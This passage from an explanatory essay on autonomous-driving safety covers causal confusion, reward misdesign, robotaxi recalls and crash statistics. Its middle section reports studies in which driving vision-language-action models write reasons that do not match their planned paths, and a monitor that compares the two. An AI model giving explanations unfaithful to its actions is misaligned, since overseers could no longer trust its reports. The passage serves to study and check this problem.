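A clone can also fail by relying on the wrong part of its input. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can score well by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

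They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used the realistic streets of the game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks with the same design learned from human driving, but only one received the car's recent path as an input:

| | With recent path | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
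| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that was better at predicting human driving drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio means little, but de Haan and colleagues got similar results in simple games when they displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Validating networks on recorded driving can therefore lead to choosing the one that drives worse.

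Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this problem that does not depend on a dashboard light. They trained networks on driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator, with the car's speed as one of the inputs. The cars stopped too often and then had difficulty starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. If a driver waits a minute at a red light and the system records ten frames a second, about 600 frames show a stationary car and only one shows it pulling away. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right for 99.8% of those frames, and the network can learn it without using the traffic light at all.

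Codevilla and colleagues responded by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would make more use of visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. Beyond a certain amount, extra demonstrations helped less and less, and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings, because most of the added driving resembled what had already been recorded. Networks trained on identical data also performed quite differently depending on their random starting values and the order of the examples.

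De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so each subset gives a different candidate driver. They then choose the best candidate by letting them drive and comparing the results, or by asking an expert about the situations in which they disagree most. Both methods require information beyond the original recordings, in which the light and the braking always occur together.

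Seven years later, the problem is still unsolved, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Except for resource-intensive methods such as DAgger, fixes have been specific to each known instance, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

### Rewards and the indifference point

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in simulation, and training favours those that lead to more reward. The developer no longer has to show the car how to drive, but must write a reward function that puts a number on every outcome that matters. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) sets out eight sanity checks for reward functions. It applies them to examples from published research on self-driving and finds flaws in nearly all of them.

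One check uses an indifference point. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash, while a parked car earns nothing. If the car crashes with probability p in each kilometre, its expected reward per kilometre is:

**1 − 100p**

This is zero when p is 1/100. The objective therefore prefers driving to staying parked as long as the car averages more than 100 kilometres between crashes. American police record about six million crashes a year over roughly 5.1 trillion kilometres of driving, which is one per 850,000 kilometres. Larger penalties move the indifference point:

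| Penalty for a crash | Indifference point | Crash rate compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | One crash per 100 km | 8,500 times as high |
| 10,000 | One crash per 10,000 km | 85 times as high |
| 850,000 | One crash per 850,000 km | The same |

A penalty of 100 probably looked severe to whoever chose it, since it cancels 100 kilometres of good driving. But almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than ride in one that crashed every 150 kilometres, and this objective gives the crashing car the higher score.

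The test doesn't predict that the car will crash that often, because fewer crashes over the same distance always score higher, and a car that can avoid them without losing much distance will do so. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means covering less distance. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 earns 10 extra points an hour, which offsets the penalty for one extra crash every ten hours. The comparison with people is also rough, because police records omit many minor bumps that a simulator would count as crashes.

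Even with a penalty of 850,000, the objective scores staying parked the same as driving like an average driver, whereas British and UN rules call for a competent and careful one. The penalty is also the same for a scraped bumper as for a death. And a network crashes constantly when it starts learning, so if the penalty is very large, it may learn never to move. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose a small penalty, which may be far from the one that would reflect what people want.

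Developers can also have the system learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of drives. Nobody then has to set the reward's numbers by hand, but the system can again learn the wrong causes. For example, if most of the drives people preferred happened to be in daylight, it could learn to reward daylight. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons.

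### Driving models that give reasons

End-to-end models remove the hand-written interfaces between the stages of driving, which can lose information. They also remove the intermediate results that engineers used to check, such as the list of detected objects. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, end-to-end models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where there are few examples to copy.

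NVIDIA's answer is Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images, writes a sentence that links a driving decision to its cause, and then plans a path for the next six seconds or so. Its training combined the methods above, starting with imitation and labelled reasons and ending with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only a path. NVIDIA also tested it in a car on city streets.

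NVIDIA argues that written reasons make a model easier to interpret and could allow safety checks while the car is driving. Both benefits depend on the reasons being related to the path the model chooses. NVIDIA reported that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%, but outside tests of openly released models have been less encouraging.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text a model had written and checked whether its path changed. For example, they turned "nudge left" for a stopped truck on the right into "nudge right" for one on the left. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any new wording can slightly change a network's output. To judge the size of the remaining change, they compared it with the change from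 blanking the cameras. They also checked how often a model's unedited statement that it would go left or right matched where its path ended.

| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning | Effect of deleting the text | Stated side matched the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 scenes |

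AutoVLA's written reasoning usually matches its path, but the path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means. The reasoning and the path probably agree because both come from the same images and driving instructions. An inspector who checked only whether they matched would wrongly conclude that the stated reason explained the manoeuvre.

The two Alpamayo models respond more to a change of meaning, but the side they name predicts the side where the path ends about as well as a coin toss. This measure may understate how well their statements match their paths, because many of the statements are about small nudges, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left still ends up on the left. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that they included many full turns. Even so, the median endpoints of the Alpamayo-1.5 paths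 described as going left and those described as going right were only one centimetre apart.

Manalu and colleagues report that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so its score does not contradict NVIDIA's 37%. Alpamayo-1.5 had been, but it did no better at matching words to direction.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 scenes, an annotator compared Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding good paths can evidently improve the driving without making the stated reasons truer.

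Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, then trained a separate model to detect inconsistencies between the camera images, each step of the reasoning and the path, and used its scores as a reward. Training with this reward scored 18% higher on their measure of faithfulness than training on path error alone, and 4% higher than an existing method that rewards agreement between words and actions. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, since a model can write a coherent justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

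Good driving on recorded scenes does not show that a model understands them either. Chembu and colleagues asked ten driving models and three general-purpose ones what was causing the car's behaviour and what would change it. At a green light, for instance, the light is a cause, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become one, and a parked car off to the side is irrelevant. A general-purpose model scored best, at 70.6%, compared with about 46% for guessing. Across the 13 models, scores barely correlated with the accuracy of the predicted paths (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 rationales that contradicted one another for a single scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect over several hundred scenes, which is a better guide to the model's usual behaviour than one scene.

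*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that compares the car's stated reasoning with its planned path during the drive, before the car acts on the plan. The monitor could detect a mismatch if the reasoning calls for a stop but the path accelerates, but it could not detect a failure to account for a cyclist in both. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that training methods only encourage consistency, and that guaranteed limits still come mainly from rule-based components outside the model. These components are much like the monitor that Koopman and Wagner recommended.

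### Whether a learned system has a specification

Collin and colleagues, who developed rulebooks further, argue that a fully learned driving system contains no explicit specification. If it hit somebody, investigators could not trace its behaviour back to one, which society might find unacceptable. When a hand-written planner follows another car too closely, investigators can check the gap it was required to keep, but an end-to-end model has no such requirement written into it.

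Collin and colleagues reply in the same paper that the rules should let anyone with a record of the car and its surroundings score a path without knowing how the car chose it. Developers can then use as much machine learning as they like, provided the paths score well. Nolte and colleagues extend this to the whole safety analysis, arguing that engineers can state the hazards, the required behaviour and the competencies before anyone decides how to build the system. They add that much of the difficulty people blame on machine learning comes from the open world. The hidden pedestrian example supports this, because engineers who forgot to specify hidden areas would also have left them out of a hand-written planner.

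The reply answers the claim that there is nothing to judge a learned system by. A car that waits for its dashboard brake light before braking violates the rule "brake for pedestrians", however it works internally. The reply is weaker on how to find and repair the cause of a failure. Nolte and colleagues could trace the problem with the hidden pedestrian to a gap in the data, but the brake-light recordings had no such gap. They contained the pedestrians and the correct response to them, and would have met any reasonable requirement on their content. The car failed because the network picked up the wrong one of two correlations, and no written requirement covered which one it should learn.

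The lack of an internal rule also limits what engineers can conclude from a passed test. Nolte and colleagues note that small changes in a network's input can produce large changes in its output. An engineer who reads a rule for a two-second gap knows what it requires at speeds nobody has tested. A learned planner that kept that gap at 50 and 70 km/h has probably learned something similar to the rule, but testers still have to check it at 60 km/h.

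## How unintended behaviour has arisen on the road

Testers cannot check every speed on every street, so some faults first appear in traffic. Outsiders learn about them mostly from recall filings and crash investigations. An American company that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company writes the report itself, including the explanation of the cause. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means installing new software on its own cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some incidents independently but cannot order a recall.

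To find the fault in each case, investigators need to know what the car detected, what action its software selected, and whether any requirement covered the situation. Two cars can break the same rule for different reasons that call for different repairs.

### Tempe, 2018: a missing requirement

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. A safety operator sat behind the wheel but was looking at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

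| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a bicycle was in the car's path, and a one-second hold on braking began |
| 0.2 | The hold ended, a warning sounded and the car began to slow gently |
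| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

Five and a half seconds is ample time to stop from 44 mph. The software lost most of that time because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed. Each time this happened, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

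Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second hold before braking because false alarms had been a problem. The hold gave the system time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over. After it, the software would brake fully only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own computer was driving.

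Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger would not have avoided hitting Herzberg. But a rough calculation, which ignores the time brakes take to build up pressure, suggests that it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph. The rule that withheld hard braking treated all collisions as equally bad. Scoring a collision by the energy transferred to the person, as Censi and colleagues suggest, would have favoured braking even though the collision was unavoidable.

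The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Uber had relied on one person's attention to cover whatever its software could not handle, including ordinary events such as a person crossing the road.

### Cruise, 2023: a sound rule in the wrong situation

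Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, required its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over after others to avoid blocking traffic. Pulling over is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor bump.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

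The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that a camera on the side of the car had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car stays still after a collision of this kind.

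The pull-over rule worked, but it depended on a fact about the collision that the software inferred wrongly. Cruise could have allowed for such errors by requiring, for example, that a car not move after any collision until it has accounted for everyone who was near it. This would have protected the pedestrian even though the software misread the impact. But it would also leave more cars blocking the road after trivial bumps, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

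### The utility pole, 2024: a wrong weight

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley at 8 mph. The software gives each object a damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, which presumably lets a car drive through a plastic bag without swerving. The software scored the pole too low. The pole also stood within the roadway, and Waymo's map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars drive.

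Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, corrected the scoring and added road edges to the map. It was already understood that cars should avoid poles, and no ranking of rules would have helped, because a car that puts avoiding collisions first can still hit a pole that its software scores as harmless. The problem was not limited to poles. NHTSA was already looking into other collisions with objects that a competent driver would see and avoid, and in May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

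### Surroundings that the design did not cope with

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops, and said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some of the cars stopped and waited at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

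The delay came from remote assistance, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a car in driverless operation. The person might confirm what a camera shows, but the ADS keeps driving, whereas in remote driving somebody steers the car from a distance. Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing a dark junction, and during the power cut they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

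An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote agents and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 40 questions a minute. If each car sends one question an hour, about 17 arrive every minute and few cars have to wait. During a power cut, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 40 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 20.

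Every car in this example follows its instructions, and a test of one car at one dark junction would find nothing wrong. The missing requirement is one for the whole fleet, such as a limit on how long cars may wait for help when many need it at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and would now give cars information about power cuts so they could cross more decisively. This shortens the queue by relying more on the cars' decisions, which the requests were meant to check.

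According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The report does not explain this design, but one possible reason is that most water on a road is shallow and stopping on a fast road is dangerous. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but in deep water the car can lose control.

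The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD but did not yet change how the car responds to deep water. Weather restrictions are useful in a storm, though they would not help if a burst water main flooded a road on a dry day. NHTSA acknowledged the interim measure but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

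### School buses: a clear rule, still broken

American traffic law is clear about school buses, and does not depend on defining a "safe distance". When a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts, though some states make exceptions for divided roads. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped near such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

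Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intended to do. A car running it could stop correctly for a school bus, then wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

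Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible requirements. The fault arose when a change to a separate part of the software made them conflict, and nothing ensured that staying stopped took priority. Waymo changed this in an update to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Austin's school district counted five incidents after Waymo had said its updates would fix the problem, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The district lent Waymo seven buses from different makers for about four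 hours of testing. A district official counted another two or three violations afterwards.

The NTSB's preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 suggests one reason the update was not enough. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The car then drove past while students were boarding. NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. The other five drivers also broke the rule, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

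The November update changed which of two aims took priority, but this change could not prevent a wrong answer from a remote agent. Remote assistance is supposed to help when the software is uncertain, but here the car had already correctly stopped, and the agent's answer led it to drive on. Waymo could have required the car to stay put until the bus moved or the software itself could confirm that the lights were off, though the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus for no reason. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

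NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that there were 19 reported violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

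Neither fact shows whether the update worked. Suppose the cars had been passing stopped buses ten times a month, six times because of the wrong priority and four times for other reasons. That makes 20 incidents in the two months before the update. If the update removed the wrong priority completely, there would still be four incidents a month, or 36 over the roughly nine school months that followed. Most incidents would then come after the update even though it did what its designers intended, and a growing fleet would add to the later total.

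Citations are a poor measure too, because police and bus cameras miss some violations. The first known incident of this fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo discovered it through its own monitoring. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after each update, would be much more informative.

### Closed freeway lanes: a repair that did not hold

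Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes, even though the company stopped freeway driving, changed the software and started again. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Incidents | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of closures |
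| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| June | | Waymo updated the software from 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
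| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that the trouble began as the car approached a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). If a planner rates merging traffic as more dangerous than a row of cones, it can select the gap between two cones as a safe path.

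The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone anyway. Combining these changes is better than adding a single new rule, because slowing down limits the harm if recognition fails.

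Waymo cars still entered closed lanes three times on 9 November, only days after the update meant to reduce their exposure to such lanes, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame that week, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. The car went onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, as Rivers (2026) recounts in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

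California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order applies only in California. Staying off freeways is also the interim remedy for the November recall, as with the flooded roads.

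Waymo said the incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each had carried a one in five chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance of seeing none. A good overall crash rate also does not answer the regulator's concern about what could happen when a car drives at speed among people on foot.

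### Why a fix may not carry over

To repair a fault, engineers have to decide what kind of mistake the incident was. They could describe the May incidents as driving between cones, entering a construction zone or entering a closed lane. All three descriptions fit, but each leads to different training data and different tests. The June filing is about construction zones, while the November recall is about closed lanes. A patch for construction zones might have no effect in a police traffic break, which has no cones or workers, whereas a human driver understands that in both cases somebody with authority is keeping traffic out.

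Waymo's other November recall followed a collision involving a car that had stopped at an officer's hand signal, then moved off after something temporarily hid the officer. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles running software older than the 17 September 2026 release, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the repair on 6 November.

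In this case and in the school-bus incidents, the car stopped correctly and then moved too soon. A learner driver could take the same lesson from both, to stay stopped until whoever stopped them lets them go. The 2025 repair, as Waymo described it, dealt specifically with school buses. Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether the two faults were related in the software, but the earlier repair evidently did not prevent the later fault.

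Engineers could try to write the general lesson as a requirement, but a broad requirement has to cover more situations. If the car must wait for an officer to release it, for example, engineers also have to specify what it should do if the officer walks away, or if the person was a construction worker waving to a colleague. A narrow patch is easier to verify because testers can replay the incident and see whether the car now behaves correctly, but that only shows that the car can handle that incident.

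Learned components make it even harder to know which situations a patch will affect. If engineers retrain a network on thousands of images of closed lanes, and nearly all of them include a lit arrow board, the network may learn to recognise arrow boards and miss a closure marked only by cones. It would then be relying on an accompanying cue, as the earlier network did with the dashboard brake light. Retraining can also change behaviour in situations the engineers did not consider. Waymo's August 2025 release shows that an improvement to prediction can disrupt how a car responds to a stopped bus, although it is unclear from the filing whether retraining was involved.

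A fleet also repeats its mistakes in a way that people do not. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May. They ran similar software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead another. Seven recordings of similar failures give engineers less information than seven unrelated ones, and engineers can easily write a patch that fits those particular closures too closely.

The same uniformity also has an advantage: a successful patch reaches every car within days, while a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. How much this helps depends on how many causes a type of failure has. If two or three causes account for most of the times that cars pass school buses, a few updates could nearly eliminate the problem. If there are hundreds of rare causes, each update will remove only a small part of it. The public record does not show which is closer to the truth,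 though the software's handling of freeway closures needed repeated repairs within a single year.

### What a better specification would have prevented

A better specification would have helped most where the software detected what mattered but chose the wrong response:

| Failure | Requirement that would have helped | How much it would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | Expect people to cross anywhere, and brake hard even if a collision is unavoidable | Probably enough to avoid the death, if the software also tracked her properly |
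| Cruise, 2023 | Stay still after a collision until everyone nearby is accounted for | Enough to prevent the dragging, but not the first impact |
| Utility pole, 2024 | None, since avoiding poles was already required | Little, because the damage score was wrong |
| Power cut, 2025 | Limit how long cars may wait for remote help in a citywide emergency | Partly, because cars would still need a safe way to proceed without it |
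| Flooded road, 2026 | Stop before water that may be too deep | Probably enough, since the software had detected the water |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Put staying stopped above clearing the way | Enough for this cause |
| School bus, January 2026 | Do not let a remote answer alone release the car | Possibly enough, if the software could recognise the signals itself |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Put closures above other freeway hazards | Partly, because the software also failed to recognise some closures |

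All these requirements are easier to write after the event. Uber's engineers had no good excuse for leaving out pedestrians who cross mid-block, since any driving instructor could have told them that people do this. The school-bus conflict was harder to foresee because each requirement looked reasonable alone. Developers can look for such conflicts by checking rules in pairs, but the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for one territory would make 19,900 pairs. Checking every pair would still miss conflicts that arise only when a third part of the software changes.

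The utility pole and the unrecognised closures show the limit of this approach, because a specification can forbid driving into a closed lane but cannot make the software recognise one. A specification can still reduce the consequences of an error, for example by requiring a lower speed when the evidence is unclear, though each such requirement makes the car slower or more likely to stop in traffic.

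In one recent case, it is unclear whether the car did anything wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time.

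Waymo's comparison, like its collision tests, starts when the child appears, so it does not show whether a careful driver would already have been going slower than 17 mph.

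## What crash statistics can and cannot show

A tester who knows how many people a fleet has injured, and over how many miles, might not need to specify what a car should do behind a broken-down van. If the fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would over the same number of miles, most people would call it a success, even if nobody has defined a safe distance. This is the most promising way round the sceptical argument, because an acceptance criterion such as a death rate is short, exact and easy to understand. But testers need enough miles to estimate the fleet's rate, and a fair human rate to compare it with.

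### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has the same tiny chance, F, of a fatal crash in every mile it drives. Its chance of completing one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − F, and its chance of completing n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. If a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. For any confidence level C, they need (1 − F)ⁿ to equal 1 − C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the distance:

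**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)**

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

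These distances are minimums, because they apply only to a fleet with no failures at all. A single death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to answer harder questions about deaths, again at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| Its death rate is below the human rate, after no deaths | 275 million |
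| What its death rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Its death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion |
| The same, if it is really 5% lower | 215 billion |

The mileages in the last two rows also give the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test if the improvement is real. The required distance grows so fast because the test has to distinguish two nearly equal rates, and halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the miles needed. A fleet much safer than human drivers can show this in far fewer miles.

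Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before releasing their cars. That is still true, but Waymo has since covered a comparable distance by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page.

### Why the miles don't simply add up

The formula works only if F stays the same throughout, but a self-driving car changes with every software release. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so at that rate a single release would take well over a year to reach 275 million miles. Waymo replaces its software much more often than that, and a release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault.

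Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety feature, such as automatic braking, to measure its overall effect, and that it assesses each new release by other methods. Grouped data are good evidence of how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but weaker evidence about the next release. The fleet currently has about three injury crashes a week, so a release that doubled that number would be noticeable within a couple of months. Crashes with a serious injury happen only about once every five or six months, so it could take years to notice that a release had doubled them.

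Rare hazards cause a similar problem. Suppose cars meet a certain hazard once every 20 million miles, and the fleet has met it 14 times without crashing. By the same formula, the chance of a crash in each encounter could still be as high as 19%. This barely affects the overall crash rate while the hazard is rare, but it could matter a great deal if the company expands to a city where the hazard is common. For example, Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so hundreds of millions of miles there provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

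Mileage is never the only evidence, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. Suppose a good design would cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a bad one would cause 2. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, engineers who were 90% sure that the design was good can now be 98% sure, while those who were 10% sure can now be only 40% sure. The conclusion that the same record supports therefore depends on how well the company checked the car beforehand.

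The death rate for human drivers can also change. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Improvements in vehicle design caused much of this fall, and Kalra and Paddock noted that these improvements could continue. Since 2014, however, the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Results for Waymo

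Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons of its cars with human drivers. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) recounts a comparison over 56.7 million miles, to January 2025, in which they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

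The company now updates its results every few months. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 83% fewer in which an airbag inflated and 82% fewer with any injury. At 220 million, to March 2026, the figures were 94%, 82% and 82% (Waymo (2026) published them in June). The close agreement is less impressive than it looks because each total includes all the earlier miles. The newest results run to June 2026 and cover ordinary streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

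| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

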